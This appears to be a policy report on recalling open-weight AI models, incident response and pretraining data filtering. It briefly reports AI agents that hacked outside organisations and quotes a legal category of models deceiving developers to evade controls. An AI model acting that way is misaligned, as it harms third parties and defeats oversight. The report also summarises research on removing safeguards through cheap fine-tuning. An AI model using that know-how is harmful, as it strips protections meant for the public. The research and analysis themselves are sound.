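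The Commission prefers to start with technical talks with providers and may use its formal powers if these are not enough, according to its FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, while more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The companies asked about copyright had not published a training summary or had ignored informal enquiries.

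On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Neither report describes a request to withdraw or recall a model. Both companies run their leading models on their own servers, where a recall would be technically simple.

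For harmful training data, the power to demand information may prove more useful than the power to recall a model. Outsiders cannot inspect the data behind most open-weight models, but the Commission can ask for documents about it and fine a company that gives false or incomplete answers. If the Commission used this power before or soon after a release, it might find a problem while few copies of the model existed.

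### Borders and files

Governments can shut down a hosted model quickly. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until it had made changes. According to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CEPS, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to take its Fable 5 and Mythos models offline worldwide, three days after Fable 5's public release. CEPS contrasts this with Italy's ban on the Chinese company DeepSeek's app in early 2025. The ban came within 72 hours, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights, including from Hugging Face.

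CEPS argues that the AI Act's legal reach is adequate because it covers foreign developers who supply models in the EU. But copies of a model can spread through mirrors and file-sharing networks in many countries, and a developer's representative in Brussels has no control over them. CEPS therefore wants the EU to place duties on distribution sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which handle most downloads.

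Borders explain only part of the difficulty. A copy on a laptop in Paris is within the EU's jurisdiction, but Article 93 is addressed to the provider, not the laptop's owner. Even if the same law applied worldwide, regulators would still have to find the copies. Duties on hosts would help more, by making removal faster and more consistent than it was for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but they would have the same limits as any other takedown.

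### American orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models as well as the data used to build them. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement because it deprives a company of what it gained from breaking the law.

The best-known case involved Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their pictures, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts despite promising to delete them. Everalbum had used millions of faces from users' photos, together with public datasets, to develop face-recognition software, which it also sold to businesses. A settlement that became final in 2021 required it to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts and any models it had developed,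 wholly or partly, with biometric data from the app's users, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

Because of the words "wholly or partly", the FTC needed to show only that the company had used the data in training. It did not have to resolve the difficult technical question of whether the software still held anyone's face, or would have worked less well without their pictures. The same approach would help a person whose letter appeared once in a training set and left no trace that current tests can detect.

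The FTC used this remedy again in 2022 against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The government alleged that the companies had collected children's data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. The companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any models or algorithms derived from it. Settlements in 2023 with Edmodo, an education company, and Ring, Amazon's home-camera business, also required them to delete models or algorithms built from improperly used data.

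In each case, the company knew where its models were and risked further penalties if it violated the order. Outsiders still had to trust the company's statement that it had deleted everything. The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, also reached third parties. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any resulting models and tell third parties to do the same. This is feasible if the third parties are a few suppliers named in contracts.

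The developer of an open-weight model has no list of everyone who holds a copy. A US federal court's injunction binds the parties to the case, their employees and agents, and people who knowingly act together with them. A student who downloaded the model a year earlier normally falls into none of these groups. The FTC could bring a separate case against a company that kept using the model, but it would need to show that this company had also broken the law.

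Ordering the developer to destroy its own copy could be counterproductive once the weights are public. Hacker and Holweg point out that keeping the base version lets investigators test whether a harmful output came from the original model or from someone's modification. If only the developer has to delete the model, the people best able to study the fault lose access to it while strangers still have copies. A better order would forbid further distribution and commercial use, which would take away most of what the company gained, but let the developer or an approved laboratory keep a secured copy for testing.

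### Personal data inside a model

European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased in some cases, including when a company has processed it unlawfully. Whether a regulator can use this law against a finished model depends partly on whether the model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, addressed this question in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator.

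The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model qualifies as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in its training set, or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. They should examine a publicly available model more strictly than one that only a company's own staff can access.

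This standard is hard to meet for open weights, because anyone who has them can keep trying until even an unlikely record appears. The developer must also document why it considers the model anonymous. If the regulator finds the documents unconvincing, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

The Board considered what follows if a developer trained a model unlawfully.

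- If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, the regulator has to judge case by case whether the earlier violation makes the later use unlawful as well.
- If another company uses such a model, it should first make an appropriate check on whether the developer broke the law. A published ruling against the developer would be hard for it to ignore.
- If the model is truly anonymous, data protection law does not apply to its operation, so the unlawful training does not make later use unlawful. The regulator can still punish the training itself.

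The Board says that regulators may order a developer to erase the unlawfully processed data or, where proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. Not every regulator has accepted the premise that a model can contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models store none, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the weights. Cooper and colleagues recovered nearly an entire book from Llama 3.1 70B, which makes that position difficult to defend as a claim about all models. It may still be right for a person whose record the model never memorised.

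Developers also have duties to inform people who already have the data. Under Article 19 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that erases personal data must tell each recipient that it has done so, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Under Article 17, a company that has made the data public must take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing it, allowing for cost and available technology. A developer could write to the makers of well-known derivatives and post a notice on the model's page. It could not contact everyone who had downloaded the file, and the law does not require it to.

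A business that receives the notice may have to erase its copy, because it is responsible for the personal data it processes. A hobbyist may not have to, because the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, but the exemption would probably no longer apply if the hobbyist published the records or offered the model to the public. The law is therefore strongest against organisations, which regulators can find and which have something to lose.

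### Do the weights contain a copy?

Copyright courts have had to answer a similar question, because their powers to order destruction usually apply to unlawful copies. Two judgments issued a week apart in November 2025 seem to conflict.

The High Court in London considered Stable Diffusion in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. During the trial, Getty, a picture agency, dropped its main claim, which was about training, because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. It still claimed that supplying the model in Britain was dealing in an "infringing copy". Getty argued that the model could be an infringing copy even if the weights did not contain its pictures, as long as making the model in Britain would have infringed copyright. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an "article" under the law, but she held that a model which had never stored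 or reproduced the pictures was not a copy of them. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court considered the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, showed that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised them and that this amounted to reproduction, even though the text exists in the weights only as probabilities. It also held that the German exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis, did not cover memorisation. OpenAI said it disagreed with the judgment, which was open to appeal.

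The evidence explains the difference between the two results at least as much as the law does. GEMA showed that the model could reproduce particular songs, whereas Getty's argument did not depend on finding its pictures in the weights. Both results fit the technical research, which shows that models memorise some items very well and most hardly at all. Carlini and colleagues recovered about a hundred near-exact copies of training pictures from Stable Diffusion, so the owner of one of those pictures might have given the London court a harder case.

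German copyright law lets a copyright owner demand that an infringer destroy unlawful copies it owns or possesses and recall such copies from distribution, unless this would be disproportionate. If the Munich court's view prevails and a model's weights contain a copy of a song, everyone who downloads the weights makes another copy. The copyright owner could then sue a cloud company or the maker of a popular derivative without relying on an order against the original developer. On the London court's view, a court could not order a model destroyed as an infringing copy unless the claimant showed that the model stores the work.

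A court may also prefer a narrower remedy. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a US lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement required it to destroy the pirated files but not its models.

Most victims of harmful training data cannot bring a copyright claim, because copyright normally belongs to the person who took the photograph or wrote the document. A patient therefore does not own the copyright in a hospital's notes, and the copyright in an abuse image may belong to the abuser. The rulings matter to these victims mainly because the same question about what a model contains may arise under other laws.

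### Laws that apply to the holder

Criminal law can reach people whom a recall cannot, because it can make possession an offence. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does this for image generators designed to create abuse images. The person with the file commits the offence, wherever the developer is and however many other copies exist. Police still have to find the file, but they often examine a suspect's computer for other reasons. A prosecutor could then charge the suspect with possessing the model without having to prove that the suspect had used it.

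The offence applies well to the 202 models that the Internet Watch Foundation found on one dark-web forum, many of which have no other purpose. Parliament could hardly have extended it to general-purpose models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 without criminalising a very large number of people who downloaded them for innocent reasons.

Older laws on possessing abuse images might apply if a model has memorised such an image. In England and Wales, the definition of a photograph includes electronically stored data that is "capable of conversion into a photograph", and US federal law has similar wording. Legislators had ordinary image files in mind, but a prosecutor could argue that the wording also covers weights that reproduce a known image when prompted. The prosecutor would have to prove that the model could do this. English law also gives a defence to people who had not seen the image and neither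 knew nor had reason to suspect that they possessed it, which should protect most people who downloaded a general-purpose model.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026. The ban on supplying a system applies if generating such material is its intended purpose, or if the system makes this a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks adequate safeguards.

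The second condition could matter for open-weight image generators, because a filter that any user can delete may not count as an adequate safeguard. Much will depend on what regulators consider a significant modification. Creţu and colleagues undid most of the effect of filtering with only a short round of further training, which a regulator might reasonably regard as minor. Because the ban applies to systems, someone who publishes only a file of weights may argue that it doesn't cover them.

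The ban on use has a larger gap because it covers only deployers who use a system to generate the material, and Article 3's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Someone who makes abuse images for themselves therefore seems to fall outside the ban, although they may be committing a crime under national law. Unlike the British offence, the EU ban also doesn't prohibit merely possessing the system.

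### How well do ordinary recalls work?

Recalls of physical products are often incomplete even when the manufacturer and the regulator both want them to succeed. At a workshop in 2017, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported that companies had corrected about 65% of the products covered by its recalls, by repairing, replacing or refunding them. Most of those products were still with manufacturers, distributors or shops. Companies had corrected only about 6% of the products that consumers had taken home.

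The rate was much higher, at around half, when companies could contact buyers directly. American car recalls typically reach between 60% and 75% of the vehicles, partly because manufacturers can find owners through registration records. Open-weight models have no comparable ownership records. Hugging Face may know which accounts downloaded a model if the download required a login, but many don't, and people pass files on.

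Samsung's recall of the Galaxy Note 7 shows what a manufacturer can achieve if it retains some control over its product. Samsung recalled the phone in 2016 because its batteries sometimes caught fire, and offered refunds or exchanges. Samsung and the mobile networks then sent out software updates that limited charging and, in the United States, eventually blocked it, which made the phone useless to anyone who wanted to keep it. By January 2017, owners had returned about 96% of the roughly three million phones. No developer can disable a downloaded model in this way.

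Suppose that 100,000 people hold a copy of a model and 6% of them delete it after a recall. That leaves 94,000 copies. If the developer could somehow match Samsung's 96%, 4,000 would remain. Each phone returned to Samsung permanently reduced the number in use, but any one of the 4,000 people who kept the model could upload it again the same day for others to download.

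## What can an incident response team do after the weights are out?

Even a well-run recall will miss many copies of a model, so the developer also has to limit the harm those copies can do. Companies handle break-ins and data leaks with a routine called incident response, which is designed for machines they control. A team dealing with an open-weight model can follow much of this routine, but must persuade other people to carry out many of the steps.

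### The standard cycle

Many security teams follow guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its current edition is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It covers any event that threatens the confidentiality of information without lawful authority, which would include finding patients' records in a public model. The work falls into these steps:

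- **Prepare:** decide who leads, who may shut a service down and whom to call.
- **Detect:** notice that something may be wrong.
- **Analyse:** work out what happened, how far it has spread and what caused it.
- **Contain:** stop it spreading further.
- **Eradicate:** remove the cause, for instance by deleting malicious software or closing a stolen account.
- **Recover:** restore normal service and check that it works.
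- **Learn:** use the experience to improve all the other steps.

NIST used to place lessons learned at the end of the incident response cycle. Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents were once fairly rare and usually over within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months, so they want teams to share lessons as soon as they learn them. They also recommend ranking incidents by factors such as likely impact and urgency, rather than handling them in order of arrival.

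A developer can detect and analyse harmful training data much as it would any other leak, because it has the data and the weights. Containment is harder. Nelson and colleagues tell teams to identify every affected machine within the organisation, but nearly all the machines that hold an open-weight model are outside it. Recovery normally means returning to a clean state, which the developer can do only for its own copies of the model.

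### Controls that disappear with the weights

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts the incident response cycle to AI models that turn out to be dangerous after launch. It lists the controls a developer can tighten, from blocking one user to destroying the model. The list was written for hosted models, and the paper warns that the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open ones. The table shows what happens to each control after an open release.

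| Control over a hosted model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Block some users, or serve only approved ones | Disappears |
| Limit the number of prompts, users or apps | Disappears |
| Filter answers, or stop users from fine-tuning | Disappears, because users can delete the filter and train the model themselves |
| Train the model to lose a dangerous ability | Works only in a new version, which people may not install |
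| Forbid high-risk uses | Remains in the licence, but the developer has no accounts to close |
| Shut the model down | Shrinks to deleting the developer's own page and copies |
| Bar a relaunch until outsiders have reviewed the model | Remains for later versions |

Meta launched Galactica, a model for scientific writing, in 2022 and closed its public demonstration three days later. But Meta had also published the model's weights, and closing the demonstration did not affect the copies people had already downloaded.

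O'Brien and colleagues worry that developers will hesitate to shut down a hosted model because customers' products would stop working. They suggest arranging substitutes in advance, especially for emergency services and other users who can't tolerate an interruption. Developers have less reason to hesitate before withdrawing open weights, because a hospital that runs its own copy can keep using it after downloads stop. Programs that download the model each time they run would still fail, as some did when Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5.

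The paper also separates containment, which limits the spread of an incident, from remediation, which fixes its cause. If someone has used a model to obtain a dangerous design and circulated it widely, the developer can't contain the design but may still be able to prevent the model from producing another. A developer of open weights can't do that for existing copies, but it can stop supplying new ones and ask for help from people who have their own controls.

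### Hosts, cloud companies and makers of derivatives

Cloud companies have the most useful controls. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large-scale AI services, including those built on open models, run on cloud companies' computers. A cloud company may be able to detect a harmful service, identify the customer behind it and shut it down. If the company itself offers the model, it can also filter answers and limit requests, which restores much of what the first column of the table lists for its own customers. These controls work best for models too large to run at home. Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs on an ordinary gaming computer, so its users can easily avoid the cloud.

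Hosting sites can remove the original model and its known mirrors, and look for new uploads. The developer should send them the hashes of the affected files, a list of known copies and derivatives, and a clear request, so that they don't have to work out what to do from a report of "a data issue". Makers of derivatives mainly need to know which versions of the base model are affected and whether they will have to repeat their fine-tuning on a new one.

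The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends replacing a withdrawn model with a safer version so that the old one becomes obsolete sooner. Many programs download a model from a hosting site by name without specifying a version, so if the developer makes the replacement the default, those programs will get it the next time they download the model. Programs that specify an exact older version will keep downloading it unless the developer deletes it. If the replacement is also faster or more capable, people have a reason to switch even if they never read the warning.

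The developer can also add a warning to the model card, the page that documents a model. A useful warning names the affected versions, describes the type of harmful material and explains what users should do. The model card on the mirror of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is inadequate because it mentions adult material but not abuse images.

### Defences that don't depend on the model

Some harms require a further step that someone else can block. Biologists commonly order custom DNA from specialist companies, many of which compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the customer got the idea from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague. Tse and colleagues include compulsory DNA sequence checks among the measures that make a society more resilient to AI.

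Companies that screen DNA orders can also update their defences. In 2025, researchers led by a team at Microsoft reported that some AI-redesigned sequences had got past screening software, and that its makers had improved it before the findings were published. The improved software still missed some sequences, but a small number of companies could install it, whereas nobody could make a million holders of a model install an update. Screening doesn't help if a supplier skips the check or if an attack needs no custom DNA.

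Image hashes offer a similar defence against the spread of CSAM. Child-protection groups share the hashes of confirmed images with online platforms, which compare them with the pictures people upload. If a model closely reproduces a known image, a platform can block the copy without knowing where it came from. A newly generated image won't match until an analyst has seen it and added its hash to the list, but every participating platform can then block further copies. This system has the issuer, signal and checker that downloaded weights lack, but it works only on platforms that check uploads, so it can't detect images that someone generates and keeps on a private computer.

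With medical records, there are fewer ways to intervene. An insurer can make fraud harder by no longer accepting a policy number as proof of identity, but it can't stop an employer or a neighbour from reading a diagnosis.

### When a released model becomes unacceptable

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer may release a green-zone model openly and a yellow-zone model under restrictions, but should suspend the release of a red-zone model. Tse and colleagues say that if a developer moves a model into the red zone after releasing it, the response "must shift to ecosystem-level responses", meaning action by the hosts, cloud companies and others who handle the model.

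The framework has no step-by-step plan for responding after the weights are out, but other parts of it suggest what a response would involve. Hosts and companies that run the model could check customers' identities and watch for misuse. Developers could examine public derivatives and share early warnings. Derivatives that are ready to run deserve particular attention, because one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for people who could not have done it themselves.

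Another response is to prepare society better for the harm. One method of judging whether a model is acceptable compares the danger from its abilities, its likely misusers and the conditions of its use with society's capacity to withstand the harm. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one society but not in a less prepared one. After release, the developer has little influence over the first three factors, but governments and companies can still improve that capacity, for instance by extending DNA screening. This work usually takes much longer than an emergency allows, so it has to begin before anyone knows which model will make it necessary.

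### Monitoring copies that nobody can see

The team also needs to know whether anyone is exploiting the material. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops that NIST held in 2025. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether a system works as intended, whether its service is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society more widely. It lists the downstream effects of open-weight models as a barrier to monitoring the last area.

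Open release causes problems in the other areas too. A developer can still test its own copy for faults and weaknesses, but it can't see how people use other copies or whether they obey the licence. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that many organisations do not check whether people use fine-tuned models to make CSAM. One participant was unsure where to report a problem with a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Another complained that efforts to track incidents depend heavily on news coverage, which would miss a case where a patient never learns how a blackmailer got their diagnosis.

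Tse and colleagues suggest using indirect evidence, such as attempts to misuse similar hosted models. Such evidence can show what kinds of misuse people are trying, but it probably undercounts the most cautious offenders, who have good reason to run a model privately.

Leaked keys are much easier to monitor, because the service that issued a key can cancel it and still record attempts to use it. A burst of attempts to use several keys that appeared together only in the training data would suggest that someone has extracted them from the dataset or the model.

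### Which discoveries must a developer report?

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act's voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* places under Commitment 9. The code, as published in July 2025, sets these limits for the first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

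| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach related to the model, such as theft of its weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a reasonable suspicion about the cause is enough for a developer to report an incident involving critical infrastructure. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

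All these triggers concern something that has happened, so finding a harmful file in the training data would not normally require a report. A report may be required if the model has given a patient's record to a stranger, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. How serious such a disclosure must be is debatable. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* says the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. A cautious developer can report anyway because, according to act legal, the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

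California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is narrower. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

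- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving certain dangerous uses or behaviours of a model. Finding keys, medical records or biology papers in training data does not by itself meet any of the four definitions. A developer could therefore find something very serious in its training data without having to file an incident report with California.

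Privacy law may set a shorter deadline than either set of AI rules. Under the GDPR, a company normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high. Publishing weights that can reproduce a record looks much more like an unauthorised disclosure than training on the record does, though a developer might argue that the training itself involved no breach of security. In the United States, federal health privacy rules generally give a hospital up to 60 days to notify patients of a breach. Those rules often don't cover the AI developer, which is one reason to tell the hospital quickly.

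### An invented case

Suppose a company released an open-weight language model 100 days ago and people have downloaded it a million times. While preparing data for the company's next model, an engineer finds a folder containing 40 working keys, 3,000 patient records from one clinic and 200 papers on hazardous biology. The released model was trained on the same folder. That model is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and California's threshold for size, so neither jurisdiction's AI incident rules apply.

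| Whom the company calls | What they can stop | What they can only reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Services that issued the keys | All further use of the keys | Damage from earlier misuse |
| Hosting site | Downloads from the official page and known mirrors | Private sharing and new uploads |
| Cloud companies | Their own service running the model | Use on other machines |
| Clinic and data protection regulator | Any continuing leak at the clinic | Harm to patients from existing copies |
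| Government biosecurity specialists | Nothing in the copies already downloaded | The chance that someone succeeds in causing harm |

On the first day, the company appoints one person to lead the response and halts any training that uses the folder. It keeps a locked copy of the folder because investigators need the original files to test the model and the clinic needs them to identify its patients. If the folder had contained abuse images, the company would have had to follow the law on reporting and preserving them instead of running its own tests.

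The team deals with the keys first, because a thief could already be using them and the services can cancel them within hours. The team also asks the services to search their logs for earlier misuse.

The company stops downloads that evening, after the keys have been cancelled. It waits those few hours so that publicity doesn't send thieves looking for keys that still work. Waiting another week would add about 70,000 downloads without making the records any safer. The host removes the known mirrors at the same time, and the cloud companies switch their customers to another model.

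In a short public notice, the company says that the training data contained private material and asks people to stop using the model. It does not name the clinic or describe the biology papers. The company also calls the clinic and starts preparing a report to the regulator, treating the GDPR's 72-hour reporting period as already running.

In the first week, researchers measure how likely the model is to reproduce each patient's record. If they find 60 records with at least a 0.1% chance of being reproduced per attempt, a persistent person could extract them, so the clinic contacts those 60 patients first. It also tells the other 2,940, because longer prompts or fine-tuning might reveal records that the tests missed.

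To find out whether the papers made any difference, biosecurity specialists compare the model with a similar one that was not trained on them, and with what a person could find through an ordinary search. They also test fine-tuned versions, since other people can make those. If the released model offers no measurable extra help, removing it would achieve little, because the papers are still in libraries. If it does offer extra help, the company treats it as a red-zone model and the specialists warn DNA suppliers privately. In either case, the company does not publish the questions the model answered well.

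Meanwhile, the host compares the weights of other models on its site with the original and sends the company a list of likely derivatives. The company writes first to the makers of the most popular derivatives and to accounts that repackage many models. It asks the host to put warnings on the rest and on any whose owners do not reply.

In the first quarter, the company has to choose a replacement for the model. Lightly correcting the existing model would be quick, but Wu and colleagues showed that an attacker can recover removed text by comparing the old and corrected versions. The company therefore makes an older model, trained without the folder, the default download. It also trains its next full model without the folder, which takes longer but gives users a better reason to switch.

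If the company had done nothing, another 90 days at the same rate would have brought the total to 1.9 million downloads. If new mirrors attract a tenth of the former traffic, the total reaches 1.09 million instead, about 43% lower. The million copies already downloaded are unaffected, and a patient's record can still be extracted from any of them.

Nelson and colleagues advise teams to declare recovery over once set criteria are met, and then write up what happened. The company can't wait for every copy to disappear, but it might close the case once the services have cancelled all the keys, the clinic has contacted the patients it can trace and the host has dealt with the known copies. It would still search for mirrors every month, and reopen the case if someone published a derivative that reproduced the records more readily than the original.

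## What can be settled before release, and how much should irreversibility count?

The company in the invented case would have had no incident to manage if it had found the folder before training. Developers can search for some harmful material in advance with the tools that investigators have used afterwards, such as key scanners and lists of image fingerprints. Hazardous knowledge is harder to find because it has no fixed format and is spread through ordinary scientific writing. Several teams have therefore removed whole subjects from the training data to test whether the model lacks knowledge of them and still lacks it after outsiders train it further.

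### A model that never read the papers

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted a language model that knew general biology but little about biological threats. As stand-ins for dangerous material, they used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge related to such threats, and 24,453 documents on the same subjects.

In the first stage of their filter, a language model listed key terms from the collection, and simple software searched every training document for them. About 92% of the documents contained too few of the terms to need a closer look. In the second stage, a classifier judged whether each remaining document was about the hazardous subjects or only shared some vocabulary with them, as a leaflet on food poisoning might. From the data for the last phase of training, the keyword search alone removed 9.4% of documents, and the search and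 classifier together removed 5.0%. The classifier needed 0.83% as much computation as training the model. By comparison, UNDO, the most promising repair for a finished model, needs more than half the computation of full retraining.

The researchers trained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. For most of the training they filtered by keywords alone, and accepted that this would remove some harmless biology text.

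A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio without knowing the material, by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the four options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting) lowered the score further. That method kept ordinary answers nearly intact in Che and colleagues' comparison. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on general knowledge.

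Filtering proved much stronger once the researchers began changing the weights. They fine-tuned the models on the hazardous collection for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles with no hazardous content quickly undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats. Most people who fine-tune a model don't want to break its safeguards, so it is useful that filtering survives harmless fine-tuning, even if a determined attacker can get past it.

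Filtering failed a simpler test. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and put the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, because they could still read and reason about information they had never learned. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defences held when fine-tuning and a supplied document were used together. The researchers note that if a model can find the document with a search tool, a person can find it too, so the model adds less. This is only partly reassuring, because a beginner may need help to understand what the search finds.

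### What it costs to undo a filter

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier defences, but running them is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that one of the *Deep Ignorance* attacks costs about $50 in rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues place more hope in the scarcity of suitable text, because the makers of the WMDP tests and document collections reported spending over $200,000 on them. Genuinely dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

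Maiwald and colleagues tested a case where the data is not scarce. Protein language models learn from protein sequences roughly as chatbots learn from sentences, and biologists use them to predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained these models with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins but barely changed their performance on others. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored the lost performance, at a cost of no more than about $80 even for the largest model, which has 3 billion weights. The sequences came from a public database, so an attacker could simply download them.

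A developer can make relearning harder by combining filtering with other training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and, at intervals, ran training backwards on the unwanted subject, much as gradient ascent does in unlearning, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a model with a billion weights then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning as it did after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, a $50 attack would cost about $1,000, which almost anyone with a serious purpose could still afford. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by training models on false information about biological threats, but this often increased the models' scores on the threat questions, perhaps because the false documents still made the models more familiar with the subject.

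### Weaker results from Anthropic and OpenAI

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic, removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

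of what the model knew beyond chance. Scores on other subjects did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model knew little to begin with, which makes it hard to say how the filter would affect a stronger one, and the researchers left resistance to fine-tuning for later work. They also had an instructive failure. The classifier that did best on artificial examples slightly raised the dangerous score when they added it as a second stage on real training data. A developer therefore can't judge a filter only by how well it sorts test documents.

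OpenAI saw even less effect in gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company reused filters from an earlier model and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut. The two did about equally well on biology tests.

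A model may learn most of what a dataset teaches from only half of it, especially if the same facts appear in many documents, so this is weak evidence against thorough removal. The two models may also have differed in other ways that affected their scores. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model lacks the knowledge that filtering was meant to remove just because its developers say in the documentation that they filtered the training data.

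How much data a developer filters out seems to matter a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says filtering works better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has not reliably prevented toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, and that nobody knows how well it can separate closely related skills such as attacking and defending computers. A broad filter makes a model less useful to honest biologists, but a narrow one may leave enough related science for the model to infer what was removed.

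Removing individual tokens (words or parts of words) may ease this trade-off, since a mostly harmless document can contain a short harmful passage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models while skipping only the tokens that a classifier marked as medical. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging. But leading models are hundreds of times larger than these, and a model that reasons well may be able to infer what its developer left out.

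### Knowledge in a removable part

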